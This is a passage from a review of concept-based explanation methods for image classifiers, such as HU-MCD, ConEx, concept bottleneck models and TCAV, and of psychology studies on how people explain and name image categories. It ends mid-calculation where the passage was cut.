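The vector $\phi_k$ is the part of the activations that belongs to concept $k$, $w$ holds the weights for the label, and $b$ is a constant. The term $\phi_{\text{rest}}$ holds whatever no concept covers. Without it, the concepts would seem to explain more of the decision than they do. In the example Grobrügge and colleagues use to introduce the method, the concepts have a completeness of 0.66, so about a third of what the label's weights draw on belongs to no concept.

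One concept HU-MCD found for "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably those of people holding up frogs for the camera. As with a pixel-level explanation, nobody had to guess the cue beforehand, but the concept also provides a description that applies to other photographs.

The pictures HU-MCD produces also seem easier to recognise. Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 people to match a highlighted region to one of five sets of concept images. Participants chose correctly 70% of the time with HU-MCD, against 43% with ACE, a 2019 method that groups superpixels, and 31% with MCD, the method that HU-MCD extends. Guessing would give about 20%, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below that. Success at this task means that people can see what the images in a set have in common, but it does not show that the classifier uses it. Better evidence for that is that HU-MCD also outperformed ACE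 and MCD when concepts were deleted from images or added to them.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with words instead of image segments. GPT-4o, a language model, generates visual attributes for each class, such as a yellow beak for a hornbill, and a segmentation program searches the images for them. ConEx drops attributes that the program finds in fewer than 15% of the class's images or that fail a test of how well they cover the object. A concept's vector is the average activation of the segments that show it minus the average for segments that show other concepts. ConEx uses this vector to map where the concept is present, then multiplies the map by a pixel-level attribution, so a region is highlighted only if it contains the concept and influenced the label. The final heatmap is the sum of these maps, each weighted by how much the label's probability falls when that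 concept's region is blanked out.

ConEx's heatmaps do well on the usual tests. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ConEx has a deletion score of 8.5 (lower is better), compared with 12.7 for Grad-CAM and 9.5 for the best competing method. In a matching task like that of Grobrügge and colleagues, 58 people were right 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% of the time with ACE. So far the heatmaps work only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, ConEx shows which concepts matter overall but not where they are.

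ConEx's way of choosing concepts is a drawback for auditing. A language model's output for a frog will include its skin and toes, and the coverage test favours attributes on the animal over anything in the background. Elisha and colleagues suggest that such concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations. Such concepts may well make an explanation look more sensible, but if the classifier relies on the hands, an explanation that cannot include hands hides that reliance without removing it.

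### Classifiers that predict concepts first

All these methods explain an existing classifier. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) changes the classifier instead. One part of the network predicts a list of named concepts from the image, and a second part predicts the label from that list alone. A radiologist who reads "bone spur: yes" can change it to "no" and see whether the predicted severity of the arthritis falls. The user can therefore test directly how a concept affects the predicted label, which TCAV can only approximate.

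Koh and colleagues tried the design on knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. There are several ways to train it. The two parts can learn separately, or they can learn together by minimising

$$\text{label error} + \lambda \times \text{concept error}$$

where a small $\lambda$ lets the network neglect the concepts for the sake of the label. On the x-rays the bottleneck cost nothing in accuracy. On the birds, an ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time, a jointly trained bottleneck 19.9% and a separately trained one 24.0%.

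The design has advantages. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted x-ray concepts with the values that radiologists had given, the typical error in the grade fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. In another test, they pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the jointly trained bottleneck. The concepts therefore made the classifier less dependent on the background, but it still relied on it heavily.

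A concept bottleneck model needs training images labelled with concepts, and those labels can be crude. The bird attribute labels were so inconsistent that Koh and colleagues settled them by majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow is. A network trained on these labels could recognise the crow first and then infer "black wings" from the species, even when the wings are out of sight. The explanation would then wrongly present black wings as a reason the network recognised the crow.

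The concept values can also carry information beyond what their names describe. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that this can happen when the two parts of the network learn together, because the values are graded. Suppose the network gives "red wing" a value of 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another. A reader sees a red wing both times, but the second part of the network can use the difference to distinguish the species. Koh and colleagues saw a sign of this kind of mismatch in a bottleneck trained on x-rays with a small $\lambda$. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly worse, when it should have improved them if each value represented only the named concept.

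*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes newer versions that avoid the manual marking. A language model lists the concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, labels the pictures with them. The labels are then only as reliable as CLIP's scores, which may not reflect what is in a particular picture.

Training a network with concepts seems to change what it represents. Koh and colleagues used linear separators, as TCAV does, to look for the 112 bird attributes in an ordinary network. The separators were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. An ordinary network may therefore not clearly represent the concept a user wants to test.

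### Reasons written as sentences

In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues presented an early system that writes out reasons for its decisions. A classifier predicted the species of a bird, and a second network used the image features and the predicted species to write a sentence. Training rewarded sentences that resembled people's descriptions of the photograph and sentences that were diagnostic, meaning that another program could guess the species from them. Neither reward depended on what the classifier used to make its prediction, so Hendricks's team called the sentences justifications rather than accounts of how the classifier decided.

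A system trained like this may mention a red eye because the species usually has one, even if the eye is hidden. The same team's *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) addressed this by checking whether a separate program could find each phrase in the image. This links each phrase to the region where the separate program found it, but that region may not have mattered to the classifier.

Current multimodal models, which accept images and text and produce text, can give a label and a reason in one reply. If the label comes first, the reason can't have influenced it, though the reason may still describe the cause correctly. If the reason comes first, it becomes part of the model's input and can affect the label, but the model can also use image features that the reason omits. Either way, the reader has to test the reason in the same way as "yellow shovel", by changing the property it cites.

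### Adding up the concepts in one photograph

Some concept-level explanations are sums that a reader can check by hand. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in the instructions for a study. A classifier labels photographs by scene, and its explanation for "golf course" gives each concept a weight. The reader ticks the concepts in the photograph and adds their weights to a constant.

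| Concept | Weight for "golf course" | Photo with grass and sky | Photo with building, sky, person and road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2.61 | 2.61 | 0 |
| Building | −1.94 | 0 | −1.94 |
| Sky | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Wall | −1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Person | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Road | −0.87 | 0 | −0.87 |
| Constant | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.71 |
| **Score** | | **8.17** | **3.78** |

The explanation for "street" has its own weights and constant. For the photograph with the building and the road, it gives

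$$2.11 + 2.06 + 1.50 - 0.88 + 1.04 = 5.83$$

Since 5.83 is more than 3.78, the explanation predicts that the classifier will choose "street" over "golf course". No heatmap supports a calculation like this. But the result depends on which concepts the reader sees in the image. If the reader also ticks "grass" because of a roadside verge, the golf course score rises to 6.39, and the prediction changes to "golf course" unless grass also adds to the street score.

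Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted the weights without looking inside the classifier. They took images in which people had marked the objects, recorded the classifier's label for each image, and found the weights that best reproduced the labels from the objects. A weight therefore shows how strongly a concept is associated with a label in those images. In one of their explanations for "bedroom", which has 37 concepts, "sky" has a larger weight (1.3) than "windowpane" (0.8). The classifier probably does not treat sky as better evidence of a bedroom than a window.

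### A different set of images gives a different explanation

The set of marked images, called the probe dataset, has a large influence on the explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice, using two collections of photographs with marked objects, ADE20k and Pascal. With ADE20k, the main concepts for an indoor hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. The explanation for "corn field" relied on field, plant and sky with ADE20k, and on tyre, sky and dog with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images.

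TCAV's concept vectors also depend on the image collection used to compute them. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed vectors for 32 concepts from each collection and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity was 0.087. The two vectors for "rock" pointed in unrelated directions (−0.024), although each separated images with rocks from images without them well. A layer has hundreds of features, so many different boundaries can separate the same two sets of images. Because TCAV takes its derivative along the vector, two nearly unrelated vectors can lead to opposite conclusions about whether rocks matter.

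Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training images, and they offer a way to measure the resemblance. They kept the classifier's features and retrained only its last layer to reproduce its original labels on the probe images. The retrained classifier matched those labels 75.7% of the time on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. A short list of objects is unlikely to reproduce the labels more accurately than the network's own features do. However, few datasets have labelled concepts, so most users have little choice of probe dataset.

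### Concepts that are harder to learn than the label

An explanation of "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door suggests that the classifier detects these things and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by training simple classifiers to recognise the concepts. They measured success by normalised average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above images without it, and is adjusted for how common the concept is. "Bathroom" scored 43.3% and "toilet" 39.9%, but "shower" scored only 18.8% and "screen door" 9.6%. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used probe dataset and 37.5% for the scene classes they are used to explain. For bird attributes the median was 2.3%, compared with 65.9% for bird species.

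If a network can barely detect screen doors, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the concepts, though, because the class scores came from networks trained for those classes, whereas the concept scores came from only a linear classifier on features from a network trained on ImageNet. Using features from a scene network made no significant difference. For the birds, however, the gap must partly reflect the method, since the bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues predicted the same attributes with an error of 3%. A network could also make some use of a concept it detects badly. The finding is still a good reason to check that a network can detect the concepts an explanation cites before accepting that explanation.

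### How many concepts can people handle?

The most widely used probe dataset has more than a thousand concepts, and some methods use all of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online to find out how many concepts are practical. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, watched the scores for four scenes change accordingly, and guessed which scene the classifier had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example photographs per scene instead of concepts.

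| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Median time per photo | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When given more concepts, people took longer and missed more of them, but were no better at guessing the label. Even eight concepts gave hardly any advantage over plain examples, and the differences in correct guesses are small compared with the variation between people (standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points). The test also favored the concepts, because it included only photographs for which the sums give the right answer. Anyone who ticked every box correctly would have scored 100%, so the errors came from people missing things that were in the picture or seeing things that weren't.

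In a separate question, participants saw how accuracy improves with the number of concepts and chose the trade-off they preferred. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%), and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should stay within 32 concepts. That is a reasonable limit on what people will tolerate, but it looks too high for them to perform well, because the biggest drop in recognition came between 8 and 16 concepts. The participants knew little about machine learning, and developers may be willing to read longer lists.

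### Names that claim more than the feature supports

A concept's name can be wrong even if the network contains a feature that influences the label. Network dissection, the method Bau and colleagues used to look for "detectors", names a unit after the marked concept whose area overlaps most with the area where the unit responds strongly. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied it to 123 units of their scene classifier. With the ADE20k dataset, unit 239 was a "pool table" detector, and with Pascal it was a "horse" detector. Around half of the units had names that didn't match between the two datasets (the paper gives the number as 60 in one place and 69 in another). Even the largest overlap may be small. For unit 239 and pool tables it was 0.069, so the area they share is about 7% of the area covered by one or both.

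Kim and colleagues made a vector for "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by how closely they matched it. The top three were pinstripes. The pictures of CEOs presumably contained a lot of suits, so the vector is at least partly picking up suit fabric. A report that a classifier is "sensitive to the concept CEO" would suggest that it represents rank in some way, but a feature for suit fabric could produce the same score.

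CRAFT and HU-MCD avoid some of this because they show concept images and leave the naming to the reader, but readers can also read too much into the images. For example, "ski pants" is a guess about what the patches that CRAFT found for the astronaut have in common. The common feature might equally be thick folds of padded cloth. In that case, the classifier could also classify a photograph of a crumpled duvet as a shovel, which a reader would not predict from "ski pants".

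## At what level do people explain their own image judgements?

People who explain why a photograph deserves a label mostly name other things in the picture and describe how those things relate to each other. The concepts they use range from "lamp" to "technology", and the mix depends partly on the label and partly on the person. Their reasons are justifications more than records of how they chose the label. Someone can name a lemon in about a second without noticing how, and has to work out afterwards what made it look like one.

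### Explaining labels to a computer

Newman, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence Humans Provide When Explaining Data-Labeling Decisions*, asked 75 crowd workers in the United States to label photographs and explain each label. The four targets were two objects ("nightstand" and "crossroads"), an action ("eating") and an attribute ("old"). Each target came with five photographs, three that showed it and two that didn't, according to the labels in Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated photographs. The workers answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" and then had to spend at least a minute explaining why. The 1,500 explanations averaged 29 words. Two researchers independently coded each one, with reasonable agreement (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

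People cited an average of 3.65 other concepts per explanation. Of these, 60% were concrete things visible in the photograph, 7% were concrete but not visible, and 33% were abstract. The average is somewhat uncertain, because Newman and colleagues also report 19,749 unique concepts, which would be about 13 per explanation. By "abstract" they mean a concept that a learner could not generalise from one instance, such as "decor", "weather" or "technology". Words like these are often abstract by the test of implication too.

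One worker defined a nightstand as "a small table placed beside a bed for people to place items on" and then pointed to the small table in the corner. The definition combines an object, its size, its position relative to the bed and its purpose. A saliency map could highlight the table and the bed, but it could not express "beside" or the purpose. A weighted sum like the one for "golf course" could not express "beside" either, because it gives the same score to a table next to the bed and a table across the room.

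About 26% of the explanations contained a general definition of this kind. The share was 42% for "nightstand", 28% for "crossroads", 20% for "eating" and 11% for "old". Newman and colleagues suggest that people may define concrete things more readily than abstract ones, although four targets are too few to establish a pattern.

The coders also classified the relations that workers described between the target and the other concepts. They counted 81% as spatial, meaning that the positions of things in the image are enough to identify them. The other 19% were functional and required some understanding of how things interact, as when a person uses a fork to eat. The functional share was 35% for "eating", compared with 9% to 16% for the other three targets.

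The workers seldom spelled out their logic. Only 15% of the explanations contained an explicit "and" or "or" that combined pieces of evidence, though many others implied one. The nightstand definition, for example, requires both a small table and a position beside a bed. In 40% of the explanations, the worker never connected the evidence to the target. One described a hotel room with a small table between the beds, and a lamp and a clock on the table, but left the reader to conclude that the table was a nightstand. Only 18% of the explanations described how the worker had reached the decision, for example by looking to the right first and then to the left.

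These habits may be specific to the setting. The workers were told they were teaching a computer, and 77% said afterwards that they would have explained the labels differently to a person. The one-minute minimum may also have led them to give reasons that people would not normally give.

### Reasons that are not in the picture

In 26% of the explanations, workers mentioned objects or attributes that were not in the photograph. They did this more often when the target was absent, because they then listed what was missing. For one photograph without a nightstand, a worker noted that the tables were not beside a bed and had no lamps on them. Others argued from the kind of room: "This is a dining room. There are no nightstands in dining rooms."

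A pixel-level attribution can't show that a missing bed was a reason, because there are no bed pixels to highlight or cover. As evidence against a label, it can only mark things that are present, like the branch in the goldfinch photograph. A concept-level explanation can include absences. In the golf course sum, for example, a photograph without grass doesn't get the points that grass would add.

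Newman and colleagues also tested how well the workers' reasons would label other photographs. For each target, they took the five concepts that the workers had cited most often, tried every logical combination of them, and kept the one that best matched the labels in Visual Genome. The best rule for "nightstand" was "lamp and bed". It picked out 873 of the 108,077 photographs, of which 322 (37%) had the label "nightstand", and it found 69% of the labelled nightstands. Its true accuracy may be higher, because annotators had labelled some nightstands only as tables.

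The best rule for "old" was "look, boat or picture", which scored 0.08 on a measure that combines the two rates, compared with 0.48 for the nightstand rule. The boat came from a single photograph of an old boat. It may have been reasonable to mention there, but boats in general are not old. The failure is partly due to the conversion to rules, which kept the names of the concepts but discarded everything the workers had written about how those concepts were related. Even so, for every target, more than half of the workers agreed that they had thoroughly taught the computer to handle similar photographs.

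### Looking to classify and looking to explain

In *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) recorded both the reasons people typed for image labels and what they looked at while forming those reasons. They showed 62 people from a university in Hong Kong 160 photographs from 20 everyday basic-level categories, including lemon, zebra, sofa and umbrella. In the first task, participants named each photograph aloud as soon as they recognised it. In the second, they saw the same photographs with the correct labels and typed why each label fitted. The researchers asked them to imagine explaining this to someone who did not know the categories, such as a very young child.

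Qi and colleagues used an eye tracker to record where each person's gaze paused. For each person and photograph, they fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of which regions the person looked at and how likely their gaze was to move from one region to another. A clustering program then sorted the participants into two groups by the similarity of their patterns. The "focused" group kept their gaze on a small part of the picture, usually the main object, while the "explorative" group scanned a wider area.

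People whose gaze was more focused named images slightly faster (945 milliseconds against 1,015), with no significant difference in accuracy. When the same people explained the labels, their gaze became much more explorative. How a person looked while naming did not reliably predict how they looked while explaining. Qi and colleagues suggest that people need only enough evidence to decide when naming a picture, but tend to gather everything relevant when explaining it.

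### Teaching a category or giving away its name

In the explanation task, 47 participants fell into the explorative group and 15 into the focused group. Explorative participants used more words that people associate strongly with sight, such as "black and white stripes". Focused participants used nouns closer in meaning to the label, as "chair" is to "sofa". They also spent less time looking at the photograph and more at the text box, so they may have relied more on what they already knew about sofas.

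Qi and colleagues call these visual and conceptual explanations, but both kinds use concepts. The two kinds also don't correspond exactly to different levels of abstraction. The researchers measured closeness to the label by counting steps in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and a broader word can be as many steps from the label as a narrower one. The study therefore compares two ways of using concepts, and provides only indirect evidence about whether the more abstract one is better.

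Qi and colleagues measured the explanations' effectiveness and diagnosticity. For effectiveness, two computer vision scientists looked at each photograph and rated from 1 to 7 how well the explanation would teach someone with no knowledge of the category to classify it. For diagnosticity, 124 other people read the explanations without the photographs and guessed the labels, with two readers for each explanation. The averages below are adjusted for the participants' scores on an English vocabulary test.

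| | Explorative | Focused |
|---|---|---|
| Typical wording | More visual | Closer to the label |
| Effectiveness for teaching (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Diagnosticity (share of labels guessed correctly) | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Readers thus found it harder to guess the label from the explanations that experts thought better for teaching, which may matter when choosing explanations for novices and experts. An invented example shows why. "It is a kind of couch" gives away "sofa" to anyone who knows the word, but teaches a small child nothing about what sofas look like. "A long soft seat with a back and two arms" teaches more, but could also describe a bench with cushions.

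The diagnosticity result is firmer than the effectiveness result because it measures what readers could do. The effectiveness ratings are opinions, since nobody learned a category from the explanations. Qi and colleagues chose the raters because they worked with visual features professionally, but these raters may have valued descriptions of visual features more than a teacher would. The instructions also encouraged participants to describe visual features. The example explanation, for an elephant, listed a trunk, a tusk and "a big triangular ear", and the researchers reminded participants of it when their explanations contained too little information from the image. Some of the difference in effectiveness may reflect how closely people followed the example.

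The trade-off is also weaker among individuals than in the group averages. In an earlier paper on the same 62 people, *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification* (2023), Qi, Zheng and colleagues report a statistically non-significant correlation of −0.16 between a participant's effectiveness and diagnosticity. People whose explanations were good for teaching were therefore not reliably worse at conveying the label. The results don't rule out an explanation that does both, for example by naming the type of object and then describing its parts.

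Wording seems to account for the connection between gaze and quality. Participants who used more visual words received higher ratings for effectiveness (a correlation of 0.50) and had lower diagnosticity (−0.36). Once Qi and colleagues took the wording into account, gaze patterns no longer significantly predicted either measure. This doesn't show that looking around a picture causes people to write more visually, because the researchers did not tell anyone how to look. People may look at more of a zebra because they already intend to describe its stripes.

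The category also made a difference. Participants used more visual words for natural things, such as ants and lemons, and nouns closer to the label for artefacts, such as laptops and umbrellas. Their gaze was also more explorative for natural things. The same person can therefore shift towards one style or the other depending on the label.

Only seven participants were native speakers of English, and the average score on the vocabulary test was 71%. A person who doesn't know the word "mane" has to describe the long hair on a lion's neck, which makes the explanation more visual for reasons unrelated to preference. Adjusting for the vocabulary score reduces this problem but may not remove it. Another limitation is that the categories were familiar. Readers can guess "zebra" from its stripes because they know zebras, but they couldn't guess the name of an unfamiliar beetle from even an excellent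 description.

### Saliency maps and human gaze

Saliency maps and records of human gaze can both be drawn as heatmaps, so researchers can compare them directly. Qi and colleagues made saliency maps for a ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM, RISE, and a version of RISE that corrects for uneven coverage by the random masks, then measured how similar the maps were to heatmaps of human gaze. With all three methods, the maps were more similar to people's gaze during explanation than during naming, and most similar to the explorative group's gaze during explanation. The corrected version of RISE matched human gaze most closely, followed by ordinary RISE and then Grad-CAM.

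Qi and colleagues suggest that saliency maps highlight everything relevant to the classifier's decision, much as people look for everything relevant when they have to give reasons. They also suggest that RISE does better because it changes the image and observes the effect, and people like explanations that cite observable causes. But the heatmaps may be similar simply because they are both broad. The explorative group had three times as many people and made more fixations per picture, so its combined heatmap would cover more of the object regardless of why people looked where they did.

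Qi and colleagues also compared hand-drawn outlines of the objects with the explorative group's gaze during explanation. The outlines matched the gaze better than Grad-CAM did and about as well as ordinary RISE. Much of the resemblance between gaze and saliency maps may therefore arise because people and the maps both favour the main object. The corrected version of RISE matched the gaze better than the outlines did, so the object's location can't account for all of it.

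A saliency map that resembles human gaze is more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, tested this with Qi and colleagues' gaze recordings for 144 of the photographs. They applied deletion and insertion tests to each gaze heatmap as if it were a classifier's saliency map. The gaze heatmaps were less faithful than Grad-CAM's maps for both networks they tried, which suggests that the networks relied on somewhat different features from those people looked at. Heatmaps of gaze during explanation were more faithful than those of gaze during naming, but still less faithful than Grad-CAM's.

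Liu and colleagues then trained a variant of Grad-CAM, with only eight adjustable numbers, to imitate the gaze heatmaps. Its maps reached a correlation of over 0.7 with people's gaze during explanation. They were more plausible than the original maps but, in most cases, slightly less faithful.

Although human gaze was not a good guide to what these image classifiers used, it can be for object detectors, which locate and label every object of certain kinds in a picture. When people searched street scenes for vehicles, their gaze heatmaps were mostly more faithful to the detectors than existing saliency maps were. Training on gaze then improved plausibility and, on most measures, faithfulness.

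### Describing one image and naming a group

Separate research, aimed at making picture collections easier to search, has examined how people describe pictures when they don't have to defend a label. For *Attributes of images in describing tasks* (1998), Jörgensen had people describe images while viewing them, for a retrieval system, and from memory, then sorted their descriptions into 47 attributes in 12 classes. People often mentioned objects, people, colours and locations. More surprisingly, they also often mentioned the picture's "story", such as what was happening and in what setting. People offer descriptions like "a birthday party" without prompting, even though no single object in the photograph is enough to identify one.

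Hollink, Schreiber and colleagues (2004), in *Classification of user image descriptions*, distinguish general, specific and abstract content in image descriptions. In their example, the same picture can be described generally as "an ape eating a banana", specifically as showing Kumba, an old male gorilla in the Amsterdam zoo, or abstractly as "a species threatened with extinction". They gave 30 people three short texts, asked them to imagine an illustration for each, and split the resulting descriptions and search queries into 1,151 fragments. General descriptions were more common than specific or abstract ones.

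This result suggests that people prefer a middle level, but it doesn't locate that level precisely. Hollink and colleagues counted both basic-level words and broader ones as general, so "dog" and "animal" fell into the same class. Their participants also saw no pictures, and copied 31% of their descriptions from the texts. The researchers avoided real pictures because viewers tend to mention whatever stands out. Someone who sees a photograph of a prime minister in a bright red sweater will mention the sweater, even if it's irrelevant to why they would want the photograph. Descriptions of real photographs may therefore contain more concrete detail than this study found.

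People use more abstract terms when they name a group of images than when they name a single one. Rorissa and Iyer (2008), in *Theories of cognition and image categorization*, analysed how 105 people sorted 100 images into groups of their own choosing and labelled the groups. The participants generally chose labels above the basic level, and often interpreted the images instead of listing what they showed. In a review of this research, Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, notes that people describe even single scenes fairly abstractly, for example as "walking" instead of "tiptoeing", but describe groups more abstractly.

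Müller also points out that people in several of these studies rarely mentioned relations or locations. In contrast, Newman and colleagues' workers often wrote that one thing was beside or on another. The difference may come from the task, since people justifying the label "nightstand" for a small table need to mention the bed beside it, but people describing the room can leave the arrangement out. However, Jörgensen lists location terms among the common ones, so the evidence is mixed.

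The tendency to name groups broadly could affect how people read concept images, which methods such as CRAFT present in sets. A reader who sees several patches of jeans might call them "clothing", when the classifier responds only to blue denim. Müller doubts that the findings carry over directly. The earlier studies used varied pictures, and people made their own groups, probably around obvious common themes. With concept images, the network's activations determine the group.

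## Why do people choose those levels?

A person who justifies the label "nightstand" by mentioning a bed and a lamp could have said "furniture" or "a brass reading lamp" instead. The choice may depend on how the speaker's own knowledge is organized or on the speaker's guess about what the listener needs. Psychologists have evidence for both, though most of it comes from experiments in which people name objects or list their attributes. These experiments are relevant to image labels because people explaining a label must also choose a level at which to name objects, and the attributes they list for chairs are close to the reasons they would give for calling something a chair.

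### Where categories differ most

Some attributes tend to occur together. Things with feathers, for example, usually have wings, unlike things with fur. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argued that the basic level is the most general level at which the members of a category share many attributes. They gave 200 students the names of objects at three levels, such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair", and 90 seconds to list the attributes of each. They counted an attribute if at least six of the 20 people who saw a name listed it, and seven judges then corrected the lists. The table gives the number of shared attributes, averaged over several categories at the middle and specific levels.

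| Taxonomy | General | Middle | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Tool, hammer, claw hammer | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Clothing, pants, Levis | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Bird, sparrow, song sparrow | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

For furniture, tools and clothing, the number jumps between the general and middle levels and then rises only a little. For birds, it is already high at "bird", so "bird" was the basic level for these city students. Rosch and colleagues had expected the basic level to be that of "sparrow" and "eagle", because anthropologists had found that folk names for plants and animals centre on that level.

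Rosch and colleagues explain the pattern by cue validity, the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. A category's total cue validity is the sum over the attributes its members share. The corrected lists had eight attributes for "chair", such as a seat and a back, none for "furniture", and no additional ones for "kitchen chair". Suppose that 80% of the things with each of these eight attributes are chairs, and that half of those chairs are kitchen chairs. The total is then 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 for "chair", 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 for "kitchen chair" and 0 for "furniture". "Furniture" scores lower than "chair" because its members have so little in common, and "kitchen chair" does because other chairs have the same attributes.

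People also recognise objects fastest at the basic level. In another of the experiments, 45 students heard a name and pressed a key to show whether a photograph matched it. They took an average of 535 milliseconds to confirm a basic-level name, 591 for a more general name and 659 for a more specific one. Someone who looks at a bedroom probably thinks "bed" before "furniture", and may use "bed" in an explanation simply because it comes to mind first.

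### Parts

Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, reanalyzed the students' lists and found that parts account for most of the jump. For objects such as furniture and tools, parts made up 20% of the attributes at the general level, 64% at the basic level and 60% at the specific level. Tversky and Hemenway suggest that parts matter because the name of a part usually describes both an appearance and a use. A handle is long, thin and the right size for a hand, and people grasp things by it. By contrast, "heavy" describes only a physical property, and "used for fixing" only a use. If this is right, parts make good reasons for an image label, because a listener can look for them in the photograph and learn from them what the object is for.

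Parts distinguish one basic-level category from another better than other attributes do. Among 20 kinds of vehicle, parts applied to a median of three kinds and other attributes to a median of six. For animals, the medians were 2.5 and 4. These results show that parts are associated with the basic level, but not that they create it.

At more specific levels, people mention fewer parts than they know about. They listed fewer for "desk lamp" than for "lamp", although the two have the same parts. They were also more likely to describe the parts they did mention. For plants and animals, 34% of the parts at the specific level came with a description, as in "red petals", compared with 10% at the basic level. "Red petals" is less abstract than "petals", because it implies "petals" but not the reverse. So a more specific label tends to get a less abstract explanation, although the specificity of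 a label and the abstraction of its explanation are separate.

### What experts notice

One of Rosch and colleagues' participants, a former airplane mechanic, listed many attributes of airplanes and distinguished between types of plane by their engines, while most of the students could say little about them. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested whether expertise generally has this effect. They recruited 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience, and compared how each group dealt with its own animals and with the other group's. Each expert was a novice about the other group's animals, so a general fondness for precise words can't explain the difference between the two conditions.

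When the experts named pictures as quickly as they could, they used specific names such as "robin" or "beagle" on 57% of trials in their own field and 21% outside it. Bird experts did so for 74% of the birds, but dog experts for only 40% of the dogs. Tanaka and Taylor explain this gap by noting that birdwatchers practise identifying species at a glance, whereas dog experts mostly train, groom and breed one or two breeds. The level at which experts name things may therefore depend on which distinctions they practise as well as how much they know.

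Response times showed the same pattern. Bird experts took 635 milliseconds to confirm the name of a species and 616 to confirm "bird", so they had almost no basic-level advantage. For dogs, their corresponding times were 731 and 638. Bird experts also listed an average of about five behaviours, such as feeding habits, for each bird species, while dog experts listed about three. An expert's reasons for a label can include facts that a still photograph doesn't show.

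Rosch and colleagues speculated that the basic level becomes more specific with expertise. Tanaka and Taylor argue that it stays the same, because even to a dog expert "dog" is the most general category whose members have a similar shape. They think expertise makes the more specific level equally accessible. The disagreement is largely about how to define "basic level", and both accounts predict that a birdwatcher will often say "robin" where a dog breeder says "bird".

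### What the listener has to choose between

A speaker's choice of word depends on the situation as well as on what the speaker knows. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in a conversation cooperate and expect each other to follow certain maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. The maxim of relation is to say only what is relevant.

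Tversky and Hemenway use these maxims to explain why people leave out parts they know about. Their participants seem to have compared each thing with others at the same level of the hierarchy. A trunk distinguishes a tree from a bush or grass, so people mention it for "tree". The alternatives to a pine tree are other trees, which also have trunks, so mentioning needles is more useful for "pine tree".

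Graf, Degen and colleagues varied the alternatives directly in *Animal, dog, or dalmatian?*. They had 28 pairs of people play an online game in which both players saw the same three pictures, and one, the speaker, typed messages to get the other to select a particular picture. When the target was a dalmatian, speakers mostly used the specific name if another picture also showed a dog, and preferred "dog" if neither did. They seldom used "animal", even when the other two pictures showed unrelated things.

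Speakers also avoided specific names that were much longer than the basic-level name, so they were less willing to write "chihuahua" than "pug". They used the specific name more often when the basic-level name fit the object poorly. For example, on a typicality scale from 0 to 1, people rated the panda 0.98 as a "panda bear" but only 0.75 as a "bear".

Graf and colleagues combine these influences in a model of a speaker who weighs the chance of being understood against the effort of producing the word:

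$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{target}) \propto L(\text{target} \mid \text{word})^{\lambda}\; e^{-\text{cost}(\text{word})}$$

Here $L$ is the probability that a listener who takes the word literally will select the target, and $\lambda$ is the weight the speaker gives to being understood. For a simplified example, suppose a word either fits a picture or doesn't, and the listener is equally likely to choose any picture it fits. Let the cost be 0.2 per letter and $\lambda$ be 4. The cost factors are then 0.165 for "dalmatian", 0.549 for "dog" and 0.301 for "animal".

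If the other two pictures show a greyhound and a squirrel, "dalmatian" fits one picture, "dog" fits two and "animal" fits all three. Their values are

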